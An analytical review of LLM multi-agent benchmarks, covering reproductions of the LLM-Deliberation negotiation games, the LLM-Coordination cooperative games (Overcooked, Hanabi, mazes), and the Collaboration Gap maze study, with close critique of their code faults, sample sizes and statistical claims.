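García and colleagues also make a small error when they argue that every acceptable deal is better for all parties than a failed one, because failure leaves each party with exactly its threshold. A deal that passes with five parties puts the sixth below its threshold, so that party would prefer the talks to fail. Failure is still inefficient, because some deals satisfy all six.

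### Faults in the code

The base game has 77 acceptable deals by García and colleagues' count, but 55 according to both the original team and Pollo and colleagues.

| Game | Original count | García and colleagues | Pollo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55 | 77 | 55 |
| New game 1 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| New game 2 | 57 | 66 | 57 |
| New game 3 | 57 | 89 | 55 |

García and colleagues attribute the difference to a bug they fixed in the game-analysis code, but they don't describe the bug. Pollo and colleagues report a fault that may be related. According to the prompts, the proposer gets 10 extra points if everybody agrees, but the evaluation script lowers the proposer's threshold by 10 points in every case. Eventix's threshold is therefore 45 instead of 55.

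A lower threshold can only add acceptable deals, which fits the higher counts. For example, the variation on GPT-4's offer with £300 million in compensation gives Eventix 47 points, which fails the published threshold but passes the relaxed one. The 10-point rule is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the count of 77, compared with 55 from the published score sheets and thresholds. Neither team links the rule to that count, and for the explanation to hold, the rule would have to add no deals in new game 1.

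The relaxed threshold may have inflated the original success rates. Under this script, Eventix's final deal in one of the greedy games, worth 49 points to Eventix, would also pass. Pollo and colleagues left the relaxation out of their own runs. García and colleagues' solo result probably doesn't depend on it, because the proposer in those runs never offered a deal below its own threshold.

Another fault is that if the program couldn't read the proposer's last deal, it used the last readable one instead, so a model could pass with an offer it had since abandoned. García and colleagues found that the program also ignored the tags models were told to put around their deals. It searched the public answer for option codes such as "A2", so a model that wrote out the amount of the grant in words could lose credit for a good deal.

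The most damaging fault for small models exposed their private reasoning. Each agent had to mark which part of its output was public. When an agent left out the markers, the program sent its entire output, including the scratchpad and the plan, to the other parties. Pollo and colleagues found that this accounted for most of the leaks in their runs. After they repaired the code, the leak rate fell from 69% to zero for Llama-3-8B and from 45% to zero for Qwen2.5-7B.

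The repair also changed which models did well. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fell from 65% to 44%, which makes sense if its agents had been reading each other's private notes. But the rate for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, rose from 10% to 35%. Some models gave too many unreadable answers to finish every game, and the repaired figures exclude unfinished games.

Pollo and colleagues don't think these faults invalidate the original findings. GPT-4 followed the format reliably, so the formatting faults would have had little effect on its scores. I trust the weaker models' original scores less.

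### Newer models and changing ranks

Several models appear in more than one of the three studies. The table gives their success rates on the base game.

| Model | Original study | García and colleagues | Pollo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13b | 57% | 80% of games broke down | 30% |
| Llama-3 70b | 60% | 40% | |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | | 30% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | | 70% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | | 80% | 55% |
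| Phi-4 | | 30% | 25% |

The two reproductions roughly agree on Llama-3.3 70B and Phi-4, but their results for GPT-4o mini differ by 25 points. The older models did worse in the reproductions than in the original. This may be partly because Pollo and colleagues compressed the larger open models to fit their hardware, which can make a model less accurate. The corrections to the code and the rewritten prompts may also have contributed.

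Pollo and colleagues got their best results from two models that DeepSeek made by training open models on the output of its reasoning model, R1. The one built on Qwen2.5-32B passed 95% of games and satisfied all six parties in 55%. The one built on Llama-3.3 70B passed 90% and satisfied all six in 65%. Without this extra training, Llama-3.3 70B passed 60% and never satisfied all six parties, so training a model to reason at length seems to help a great deal. But a much smaller model of the same family, with 7 billion parameters, failed all ten of its games in García and colleagues' tests.

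By early 2025, open models had nearly solved the base game, as measured by success rate. No scores for models released in 2026 seem to be public, and there is little reason to expect the base game to distinguish between them.

The harder games might distinguish between models better, but the ranking depends on the game. Pollo and colleagues ran three models on all of these games. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study.

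| Game | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-Small | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81% | 85% | 80% | 55% |
| Base, reworded | 86% | 95% | 60% | 55% |
| New game 1 | 65% | 80% | 25% | 35% |
| New game 2 | 70% | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| New game 3 | 86% | 80% | 0% | 55% |

Mistral-Small, an open model, nearly matches GPT-4 on the base game but never passes new game 3, which was one of GPT-4's two easiest. Qwen2.5-72B is ahead of GPT-4 on three of the games but 40 points behind on new game 2. These differences are too large to be explained by the small sample of 20 runs per cell. Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't support an objective comparison of models' negotiating skill. A more modest reading is that it supports comparisons on a given game, but that an overall score would depend heavily on which games it included.

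### What happens when the prompt changes

The original prompt experiments covered only some combinations of reasoning steps. Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 ways of switching four steps on or off: scoring past deals, inferring what others prefer, generating candidate deals, and planning. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%.

GPT-4o mini scored 5% when the prompt asked for every step except inferring what others want. Adding that step brought it to 60%. But it did best, at 65%, with none of the four steps, so the inference clearly isn't always necessary. To see the typical effect of each step, one can average the eight combinations that include it and compare them with the eight that don't:

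| Step | GPT-4o mini, with / without | Qwen2.5-72B, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Score past deals | 43% / 52% | 88% / 86% |
| Infer others' preferences | 53% / 43% | 86% / 88% |
| Generate candidates | 46% / 49% | 87% / 88% |
| Plan | 47% / 48% | 89% / 85% |

For GPT-4o mini, inferring preferences helps a little on average and scoring past deals hurts a little, as in the original results for GPT-4. Planning makes no difference. For Qwen2.5-72B, hardly any of the steps makes a difference. The large effects in the original study may therefore be specific to GPT-4, or to particular combinations of steps.

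García and colleagues report that their prompt experiments with GPT-4o mini agree with the original study. I think the agreement is weak. Four of their six prompts scored exactly 70%, including the one with all the steps, which had lowered GPT-4's score to 15% in the original study. The prompt without any steps scored 30%. With a similar prompt, the same model scored 65% in Pollo and colleagues' tests, the highest of their 16 results.

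An evaluator could change which model wins by choosing the prompt. In the original study, GPT-3.5 would have beaten GPT-4 if both had used the full prompt. But of these two models, Qwen2.5-72B was ahead under all 16 prompts, by between 20 and 85 points. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which proposes a negotiation protocol for LLM agents, cites a reproduction of LLM-Deliberation as a warning about this kind of sensitivity. For that reason, the paper tests its protocol on two different models.

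### A simple rule that reaches unanimity more often than GPT-4

In the original study's baseline without a language model, the parties take turns adjusting a random deal, each starting with its most important issue and stopping once the deal meets that party's threshold. Pollo and colleagues could not reproduce this baseline's published results, because the code was missing and the original team had not clearly defined how to rank issues by importance. They instead let each party go through the issues in random order. Each cell shows the success rate, then the rate of unanimous deals.

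| Game | Rule, most important issue first | Rule, random order | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 37%, 28% | 63%, 47% | 81%, 33% |
| New game 1 | 46%, 22% | 79%, 70% | 65%, 10% |
| New game 2 | 62%, 20% | 68%, 58% | 70%, 40% |
| New game 3 | 79%, 28% | 83%, 82% | 86%, 81% |

The random-order rule satisfies all six parties more often than GPT-4 does in every game, though by only one point in new game 3. It also passes more often than GPT-4 in new game 1. Its unanimity rate in new games 1 to 3 is about three times that of the original rule, so Pollo and colleagues understate its performance when they describe the two rules as comparable.

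A random order may help because a party that starts with its most important issue often claims something that others badly want, such as the size of the grant. In a random order, it may reach its threshold through issues that matter less to everyone else. This is only a guess, but it suggests that a party can accommodate others by accident, by not asking for more than it needs.

The comparison with GPT-4 has limits. Pollo and colleagues say they kept the rest of the procedure unchanged, so the figures for their rule, like those for the original rule, are probably shares of distinct deals rather than of games played. Their rule also gives every party more power than the real game does, because each can edit the deal directly, whereas LLM agents have to persuade the proposer. García and colleagues point out that passing a deal around like this is still a form of interaction. The rule shows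 that the parties can often satisfy everyone without arguing or modeling each other's minds, provided that they stop once they have enough.

### Every game is a construction project

Abdelnabi and colleagues presented their games as diverse and gave other researchers a prompt for generating more. Pollo and colleagues noticed that all five existing games involve a construction project. They ran the prompt ten times with GPT-4 and got ten more construction projects. When they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, the model produced other settings, including a military budget and conference planning.

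The games resemble each other numerically too. Between 7.6% and 7.9% of deals pass in each one, as the original team intended. The share of zeros in the score sheets, a rough measure of how many issues the parties don't care about, varies from 24% to 43%. Pollo and colleagues admit that a narrow range on a few statistics doesn't prove the games lack variety.

The similarity of the settings seems the more serious problem. Disputes between developers, environmentalists and unions are common in the news, and a model's training data surely includes thousands of reports about them. If good scores come largely from guessing what such parties want, they may not carry over to negotiations in which the other side's interests are unusual or hidden. Testing LLM-Deliberation with preferences that contradict the parties' roles would be a fairly easy way to find out, but nobody has done it yet.

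### Greedy players and saboteurs, again

Both teams also repeated the experiments in which some agents are greedy or want the talks to fail. These are Pollo and colleagues' success rates, with the original GPT-4 figures for comparison. The Environmental League is the counterpart of the Green Alliance in the original wording of the base game.

| Who misbehaves | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 |
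|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55% | 85% | 81% |
| Environmental League is greedy | 80% | 95% | 57% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project are greedy | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| Proposer is greedy | 45% | 50% | 27% |
| Everybody is greedy | 50% | 15% | 26% |
| Saboteur chooses its own target | 90% | 85% | 63% |
| Saboteur has an assigned target | 70% | 85% | 58% |

A greedy proposer worsened outcomes with all three models, but a greedy Environmental League raised the agreement rate for both newer models. Pollo and colleagues suggest that a single stubborn party may push the others into earlier concessions or broader coalitions. Another possible explanation is that, according to the score sheets, the ministry that pays the grant has a veto and also gains from stronger environmental protection. A greedy Environmental League may therefore steer the proposer towards something the ministry already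 wanted.

GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 55% to 90% with a saboteur that chose its own target, and García and colleagues saw it rise from 70% to 90%. This improvement is harder to explain. Some of the contrast with GPT-4 may come from the scoring, because the original team used a stricter rule for passing in the sabotage games. If the reproductions applied the ordinary five-out-of-six rule, their games were easier to pass, but that can't explain an increase. García and colleagues think the proposer mostly ignores the other agents anyway, which would explain why sabotage does no damage but not why agreement improves.

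The effects on individual parties held up better. In Pollo and colleagues' runs, the Environmental League kept a higher score when prompted to be greedy, and the union scored lower when the saboteur had instructions to target it. The greedy prompt had a stronger effect on Qwen2.5-72B than on GPT-4o mini. In the last round, the gap between the greedy party's score and the group's was about 25 points with Qwen2.5-72B and 13 with GPT-4o mini.

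Pollo and colleagues consider the original claim about greedy and adversarial agents confirmed, including that they harm the group. Their agreement rates support this harm only for a greedy proposer and, less consistently, for a group in which everyone is greedy. The better-supported finding is that a few words in a prompt can shift points from one party to another, even when the success rate stays the same or rises.

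## LLM-Coordination: cooking, card and maze games played as a team

The parties in LLM-Deliberation want different things, so talks may fail because their interests conflict as well as because the models lack skill. LLM-Coordination, a benchmark that Agashe and colleagues built at the University of California, Santa Cruz, removes this conflict by using four pure coordination games, in which both players share one score. The benchmark dates from 2023, and a revised version appeared in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

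In one part of the benchmark, LLM agents play whole games with copies of themselves or with unfamiliar partners. In the other part, CoordinationQA, models answer multiple-choice questions about single moments in those games. The four models that played whole games (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mixtral 8x7B) date from 2023 and 2024, and later tests have used stronger ones.

### Overcooked-AI: two cooks in one kitchen

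In Overcooked-AI, two cooks make onion soup. They put three onions into a cooker, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a plate and carry it to a delivery point. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, whoever makes it. There are five kitchens:

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and get in each other's way. |
| Asymmetric Advantages | The cooks work in separate areas. Each can make soup alone, but each is closer to different things. |
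| Coordination Ring | The cooks move around a narrow ring and block each other unless they go the same way. |
| Forced Coordination | One cook can reach only the onions and plates, the other only the cookers and the delivery point. |
| Counter Circuit | A corridor runs around a long counter, and handing onions across is quicker than carrying them around. |

Both cooks can see the whole kitchen but can't talk, so each has to infer the other's next action from that cook's position and inventory.

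### Hanabi: seeing only the partner's cards

Hanabi is a card game with 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, so the maximum is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

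- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a number, which points out every matching card in the partner's hand. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard a card.** The team gets a token back, and the player draws a new card.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next card for its pile, the team scores. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when the team completes the piles or loses all its lives, or after each player takes one last turn once the deck runs out.

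Hints are scarce. After the deal, 40 cards remain in the deck, so the team can make at most 42 plays and discards, including the two final turns. A perfect game needs 25 plays, leaving at most 17 discards. With eight starting tokens, one for each discard and one for each completed pile, the team can give about 29 hints, slightly more than one per card played. Identifying a card fully often takes two hints, one for its colour and one for its number. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content, for instance by assuming that their partner wouldn't mention a card unless it was time to play it.

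### Collab Capture and Collab Escape: two maze games

The other two games take place in a maze of connected rooms. In Collab Capture, the players chase a thief who always moves away from them. Buttons in other rooms open and close the doors, and only the players can use them. In some of the four starting arrangements, the players have to approach the thief from both sides. In others, one player has to give up the chase and open a door for the partner, or close one to block the thief.

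In Collab Escape, the players must repair two generators to open an exit while a killer hunts them. The team wins if either player gets out. One player may have to lure the killer away, or finish a repair instead of running. It isn't entirely clear whether a capture ends the game. According to an appendix, both players lose if the killer catches either one, but Agashe and colleagues also describe sacrificing oneself for the partner as a useful strategy.

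### How much the scaffold does

The scaffold's memory and move translator do some of the work that a human player would do.

In one example from Overcooked, the model plays Alice, who is holding an onion while her partner Bob stands empty-handed beside a cooker. The model is given the distance to every object and told that the two players have agreed to follow certain conventions. The cooker is six steps away and Bob is blocking the path, but both cooks can reach one shared counter. The model chooses from nine moves, including waiting and moving out of the way. A sensible choice would be to put the onion on the shared counter for Bob. The model only has to name that move, and the translator works out the steps.

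In Hanabi, the scaffold lists what each card in either hand could still be, given the hints so far. It also gives the next card that each pile needs, because models often got this wrong when they had to count. This makes the game easier than it is for a human player, who has to remember what the partner has heard and infer what the partner now believes. The model can read those beliefs in its prompt and only has to decide how to act on them.

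Agashe and colleagues add two more steps for Hanabi. Before each move, they use a separate prompt to have the model explain its partner's last action and suggest what the partner most needs to know. They also use this theory-of-mind step in the maze games. After the model chooses a move, they use another prompt to have it check that the move follows the rules and won't end the game immediately.

### Self-play in the kitchen

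In Overcooked, LLM-Coordination compares language models with two kinds of agents trained by reinforcement learning. One kind trained by playing with itself, using a standard method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The other kind trained with Population-Based Training (PBT), which trains several agents at once and replaces the weaker ones with modified copies of the stronger ones. The table gives average points per game when both cooks are the same type of agent.

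| Player | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 199 | 167 | 191 | 152 | 122 |
| PBT | 217 | 190 | 174 | 170 | 140 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 173 | 260 | 140 | 180 | 160 |
| GPT-4o | 160 | 167 | 67 | 120 | 160 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 | 200 | 113 | 47 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 33 | 47 | 40 | 67 | 53 |

GPT-4-turbo beat both trained agents in three of the five kitchens. It lost to both in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where it fell more than two soups short of the better one. Agashe and colleagues write that it matches or outperforms the overall performance of the trained agents across all layouts. That is true only of the total over the five kitchens, where GPT-4-turbo scored 913 points and PBT scored 890.

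GPT-4-turbo delivered three and a half more soups than PBT in Asymmetric Advantages, but only half a soup more in Forced Coordination. Its averages and error margins are consistent with three games per kitchen (scores of 160, 180 and 180 in Cramped Room, for example), so a lead of half a soup is very weak evidence that it played better.

GPT-4-turbo's biggest win came in Asymmetric Advantages, the kitchen that needs the least coordination because each cook can make soup alone. Even Mixtral, which did badly in most kitchens, beat the trained agents there. GPT-4-turbo's two losses came in kitchens where the cooks easily block each other. This suggests that it was better at deciding what to do next than at staying out of its partner's way. Counter Circuit doesn't quite fit this pattern because the cooks can block each other there too, though they can avoid the corridor by passing onions across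 the counter.

The two types of player also face somewhat different tasks. A trained agent has to learn every step of every walk, while the LLM agent's translator finds the path. But the LLM had no practice, and it is impressive that a general-purpose model got this close to specialised programs from a description of the rules. It was far slower than those programs, though: in an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4-turbo took about eight seconds per move when it reasoned before answering, and one second when it didn't.

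In the same earlier version, the researchers removed the partner's location and inventory from the Overcooked prompt. The team made one fewer delivery per 100 time steps in each of the two kitchens they tested. The researchers call this effect minimal and conclude that the main challenge is understanding the kitchen. But Overcooked-AI games normally last 400 time steps, and at that length GPT-4-turbo's score in Cramped Room comes to only about two deliveries per 100 steps. If the test games were also that long, losing one of those two deliveries would be a large effect, and information about the partner would matter more than the researchers suggest.

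### Self-play in Hanabi

In Hanabi, the programs that trained for the game are far ahead.

| Player | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.1 |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 24.0 |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 23.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3 |

Agashe and colleagues give two reasons: Hanabi punishes mistakes more than Overcooked does, and it requires players to consider what their partner believes and how the partner will interpret a hint. They then removed the two extra steps from GPT-4-turbo's scaffold, which helps separate these explanations.

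| Scaffold | Average score | Games in which the team lost all three lives |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind step and verification | 13.3 | 0% |
| Verification only | 10.3 | 0% |
| Neither | 4.3 | 100% |

Without the two steps, the team lost all its lives in every game. Under the rules in the model's prompt, a team that loses its third life scores zero, however many cards it has placed. The earlier version of the paper reported a score of 0 for this condition. The revised version reports 4.3, presumably because it counts the cards placed before the third mistake. Under the prompt's rule, the team scores 0 without the two steps, compared with 13.3 with them.

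The verification step is only another prompt to the same model and contains no advice on how to play, so the higher score doesn't show that the scaffold supplied the skill. GPT-4-turbo could often recognise a fatal move when asked to check it, but it didn't reliably check its moves unasked. The bare model's score of 4.3 therefore understates what it could do, while 13.3 overstates how well it would play without the check. Which figure is more useful depends on whether a deployed agent would have such a check.

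The later study *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* criticises this kind of test because independently developed agents are unlikely to adopt such specialised scaffolds. It also argues that games like Overcooked are too complex to isolate basic coordination skills.

The benefit of the theory-of-mind step is less certain. It added three points, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, but the error margins are consistent with only three games per condition. With so few games, the gain could still be due to chance.

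Verification fixed the fatal mistakes, but GPT-4-turbo still scored only about half the possible points. Its team never lost all its lives and never completed the piles, so its games must have ended because the deck ran out. The model was wasting turns by discarding too much or by giving hints that led to too few plays. This supports the researchers' view that it was weak at communicating through hints, although they did not publish a count of wasted hints, which would settle the question. Newer models have only partly closed the gap, and even the best of those tested in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 15 to 18 points.

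### Self-play in the mazes

The maze games were easier for LLM agents. The researchers ran three trials of each starting arrangement, for a total of 12 games of Collab Capture and 6 of Collab Escape. The simple baseline was a greedy program.

| Player | Captures | Average turns to capture | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 of 12 | 3.5 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4-turbo without theory-of-mind step | 12 of 12 | 4.75 | 3 of 6 |
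| GPT-4o | 12 of 12 | 7.2 | 4 of 6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 of 12 | 7.6 | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 of 12 | 8.4 | 2 of 6 |
| Greedy program | 6 of 12 | 6.0 | 0 of 6 |

The greedy program's failures show that these games require some planning. In Collab Capture, a player that only runs towards the thief never stops to open a door for its partner. But Mixtral, which could barely play Hanabi, caught the thief in all but one game, so success rates in Collab Capture hardly distinguish the models. The number of turns is more informative, as GPT-4-turbo needed about half as many as GPT-4o.

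Agashe and colleagues argue that the theory-of-mind step helps more in Collab Escape because players have to consider what their partner needs and sometimes sacrifice themselves. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is a difference of two games out of six.

### How self-play leads to private conventions

Much of the trained Hanabi programs' skill consists of private conventions, which arise from the way the programs learn.

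Suppose two copies of a program start by playing at random. In some games, one copy happens to hint "red" and the other happens to play its leftmost card, which scores a point. Reinforcement learning then makes the first copy slightly more likely to hint "red" when its partner's leftmost card is playable, and the second slightly more likely to respond by playing that card. After millions of games, "red" reliably means "play your leftmost card", even if that card is blue. Such a code is useful when hints are scarce, because one hint can carry both its literal content and the instruction.

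The code is arbitrary, though, and "green" would have worked just as well. If each of the five colours has its own meaning, the same five meanings can be assigned in 5! = 120 ways, all of which score equally well in self-play. Chance events early in training determine which one a program learns, so two programs trained separately will usually learn different codes. If one hints "red" to mean "play" and the other interprets it as "discard", they may throw away a card they can't replace.

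The same thing can happen without hints. In Coordination Ring, two copies of a program may both learn to always walk clockwise. This works until one of them is paired with a partner that walks the other way, because neither copy has learned to step aside.

Self-play gives a program no reason to avoid codes that only its copies understand, because its partner changes along with it and can always follow them. The problem doesn't show in the score either, since such a code scores as well as one that any sensible player could follow. The obvious test is cross-play, in which the program plays with partners it didn't train with.

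### With unfamiliar partners in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Agashe and colleagues chose partners that use few private conventions. These were programs trained with Off-Belief Learning (OBL), which learn to interpret a partner's earlier moves as if they came from a fixed, known way of playing. OBL-1, the first level, assumes a partner that plays at random. A random player's hints contain no hidden messages, so OBL-1 learns to take each hint at face value. Each higher level assumes a partner from the level below, so it can read somewhat more into its partner's moves. The researchers paired GPT-4-turbo with OBL-1 and OBL-4, and did the same with the Simplified Action Decoder, which had trained by self-play.

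| Player | With its own copy | With OBL-1 | With OBL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.7 ± 0.5 | 11.3 ± 4.0 | 8.0 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.7 ± 0.3 | 15.0 ± 2.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |

The trained program lost more than half of its score when it played with an unfamiliar partner, while GPT-4-turbo stayed close to its self-play level. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4-turbo never having trained for the game. It relies on the written description and common sense, so it never had a chance to develop a code with a copy of itself.

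The direct comparison is less certain than it appears in the table, because each cell covers only three games. With OBL-1, GPT-4-turbo leads by 3.7 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points. Its 4-point lead with OBL-4 is much more certain, with a standard error of about 1. The paper's revision also changed the trained program's figures, raising its score with OBL-4 from 5.3 to 8.0.

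Agashe and colleagues conclude that GPT-4-turbo's coordination doesn't degrade with a new partner. This holds for OBL-1, but with OBL-4 the score fell slightly below the self-play level. OBL-4 may have relied on its partner to infer more from its moves than GPT-4-turbo did. A player that takes every hint literally can work with almost any partner, but it can't score very high. Two OBL programs playing together score about 24 points, far more than the 12 or 15 they scored with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo was robust partly because its self-play score was already low.

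### With imitations of human cooks

In Overcooked, the unfamiliar partners were human proxies that Carroll and colleagues had trained. GPT-4-turbo played one game from each of the two starting positions in every kitchen. The table compares it with three other players paired with the same kind of partner:

- an imitation of human play, similar to the proxy itself
- a PPO agent that trained with such an imitation as its partner
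- Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), a method that prepares agents for people by training them with partners that have hidden preferences of their own

Each cell gives the score from the first position and then from the second. The last row repeats GPT-4-turbo's self-play score.

| Player | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
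| Imitation of human play | 104, 110 | 137, 138 | 59, 70 | 21, 31 | 38, 44 |
| PPO trained with an imitation | 156, 164 | 73, 179 | 126, 130 | 59, 77 | 70, 58 |
| HSP | | 300, 217 | 160, 161 | | 107, 107 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 160, 160 | 180, 200 | 160, 140 | 120, 80 | 140, 100 |
| GPT-4-turbo with its own copy | 173 | 260 | 140 | 180 | 160 |

GPT-4-turbo beat the PPO agent in nine of the ten comparisons without any practice, a strong result because the PPO agent had practised with almost exactly this kind of partner. GPT-4-turbo lost clearly to HSP in Asymmetric Advantages and was roughly level with it in the only other two kitchens with HSP results.

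GPT-4-turbo scored lower with the proxies than with its own copy in four of the five kitchens, although the researchers call LLM agents robust to unseen partners. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, its score fell from 180 to 120 in one position and 80 in the other. The change of partner probably explains much of this drop. A human imitation paired with a proxy barely delivers one soup in that kitchen, so GPT-4-turbo's four to six soups are a good result. The agreed conventions in the prompt may also have mattered, since GPT-4-turbo's copy had received them too but the proxy had not.

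A single game per position is very little evidence. The researchers ran only one because of the cost, and they note in the earlier version that GPT-4-turbo's self-play scores varied by no more than one delivery. Its scores may vary more with a partner that is less predictable than a copy of itself. No people took part in any of these tests, so they don't show how well GPT-4-turbo would have cooked with a person.

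### CoordinationQA: questions about single moments

A game score doesn't show which ability an agent lacked. For CoordinationQA, Agashe and colleagues picked 66 difficult situations by hand (25 from Overcooked, 28 from Hanabi and 13 from the mazes) and wrote three questions about each, 198 in all:

- **Environment comprehension** questions ask about the state of the game. In one, a cooker contains three of the three onions it needs, and the model has to say how many are still missing.
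- **Theory-of-mind** questions ask what the partner needs to know, what the partner's last action implies, or what the partner will do next.
- **Joint planning** questions ask for the best next move, which is also what an agent has to decide on every turn of a real game.

The researchers discarded situations without a clear best answer.

One of the theory-of-mind questions comes from the first turn of a game of Hanabi. All five piles are empty and nobody has given a hint. Alice sees that Bob holds a red 3, a white 1, a green 3, a white 4 and a blue 4. Which hint would let Bob know he can play a card?

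Only the white 1 is playable, because every pile has to start with a 1. The right hint is "1". Bob still wouldn't know the card's colour, but he wouldn't need to, since any 1 can be played on an empty table. "White" would also point out the white 4, so Bob couldn't tell which card to play, and "red", "green", "blue", "3" and "4" wouldn't point out the white 1 at all. To find the answer, a model has to compare what Bob would know after each hint with what he needs to know. The question gives some help by revealing that the aim is to get Bob to play. In a real game, Alice would first have to decide whether to give a hint at all.

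Another published example tests theory of mind less well. The question is what a player can infer from the partner's previous action, but the description doesn't include that action. It does show that one of the player's cards must be the white 5 and that the white pile needs a 5. The expected answer is presumably to play that card, which a model could work out without thinking about the partner.

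GPT-4-turbo did best overall, answering more than 80% of the environment questions correctly. GPT-4-turbo's theory-of-mind score was 54% in the earlier version of the paper. No model reached 40% on joint planning, and some open models did worse than random guessing.

GPT-4-turbo outscored trained agents in three Overcooked layouts, even though it picked the wrong move on most of the planning questions. The two parts of the benchmark measure different things, and neither score predicts the other in any simple way. One reason for the discrepancy is that the questions cover unusually difficult moments, while most turns in Overcooked are routine. Another is that the questions accept only the best move, whereas a cook who makes the second-best move usually still delivers the soup. Because a Hanabi player may have 16 legal moves, a planning score just under 40% can also be well above chance and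 still be poor.

Agashe and colleagues nevertheless looked for a relationship. They correlated each model's average game score with its score on each type of question:

| Game | Environment comprehension | Theory of mind | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Hanabi | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Collab Capture | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Collab Escape | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

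LLM-Coordination reports that theory of mind correlates more strongly with success in Hanabi than in Overcooked, as the rules would suggest. But theory of mind has the lowest correlation of the three abilities in every game, even Hanabi. More importantly, each figure rests on only four models. With so few data points, chance remains a plausible explanation for any correlation below about 0.95, and a 95% confidence interval around the 0.66 for Overcooked would run from about −0.8 to 0.99. GPT-4-turbo was also the strongest model in general, and GPT-3.5-turbo and Mixtral were much weaker, so nearly any two tests of ability would correlate across this group. The rules of the two games are better evidence than these correlations that Hanabi depends more on theory of mind than Overcooked does.

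## Teamwork tests with newer models and with people

GPT-4-turbo scored about half the available points in Hanabi, and Agashe and colleagues never paired it with a person. Later studies test newer models, and some pair them with live people or better imitations of people. In the largest of these studies, the agents can talk freely, which the rules of Overcooked-AI and Hanabi forbid.

### Two halves of one map

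*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse a model does at a task when it has to share the task with a partner. The study used mazes because an agent can solve them alone or with a partner, whereas most team games can't be played alone.

Each maze is a grid of 6 × 6 cells, about 30% of them walls, and the shortest route takes seven to nine steps on average. Each of the two agents gets a copy of the maze with about half the cells hidden, and the whole map is visible only when the copies are combined. The agents discuss the route one step at a time, and a step counts only if both agree to it. The game ends when an agent announces that they have reached the goal, or after 50 turns.

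The agents get no instructions on how to refer to cells or who should lead. In one game between two copies of Grok-3, a model from xAI, one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. The coordinates of the start and the goal are the same in either order, so the misunderstanding wasn't immediately obvious. Davidson and colleagues call the work of preventing such mix-ups "grounding", a term from research on human conversation for making sure that both sides understand the same words in the same way.

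GPT-4.1 reads each transcript and extracts the agreed route. A program then checks the route against the maze under many possible coordinate systems and keeps the most favourable reading. The researchers report a success rate and a "weighted outcome", which gives credit for partial progress:

weighted outcome = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

Here *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance from the pair's last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route is eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, it scores (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75, even though it has failed to solve the maze.

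### Alone and with a copy

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models from 2024 and 2025 in three conditions, with 100 runs of each:

- one agent sees the whole map
- one agent sees both half-maps
- two copies of the model see one half-map each

The condition with both half-maps is the fairest comparison for the pairs, because combining two partial maps is already difficult for some models. Half the models solved nearly every maze when they saw the whole map, and about a third did clearly worse with two half-maps. Nearly all did worse still when they had to work with a copy of themselves. These are the results for nine of the pairs:

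| Model, paired with its own copy | Mazes solved | Weighted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Grok-4 | 84% | 0.92 |
| Grok-3-mini | 82% | 0.90 |
| o3 | 66% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 0.48 |
| Grok-3 | 13% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1% | 0.39 |

GPT-4.1-mini can solve these mazes alone, but two copies together solved only one in a hundred. Their weighted outcome of 0.39 does not reflect how rarely they finished.

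GPT-5 is the main exception. Its few failures came from a coordinate system that the checking program didn't recognise, and it lost hardly any performance on mazes of 8 × 8 and 10 × 10 cells. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, almost closed the gap, although Davidson and colleagues call it a fundamental problem with today's leading models.

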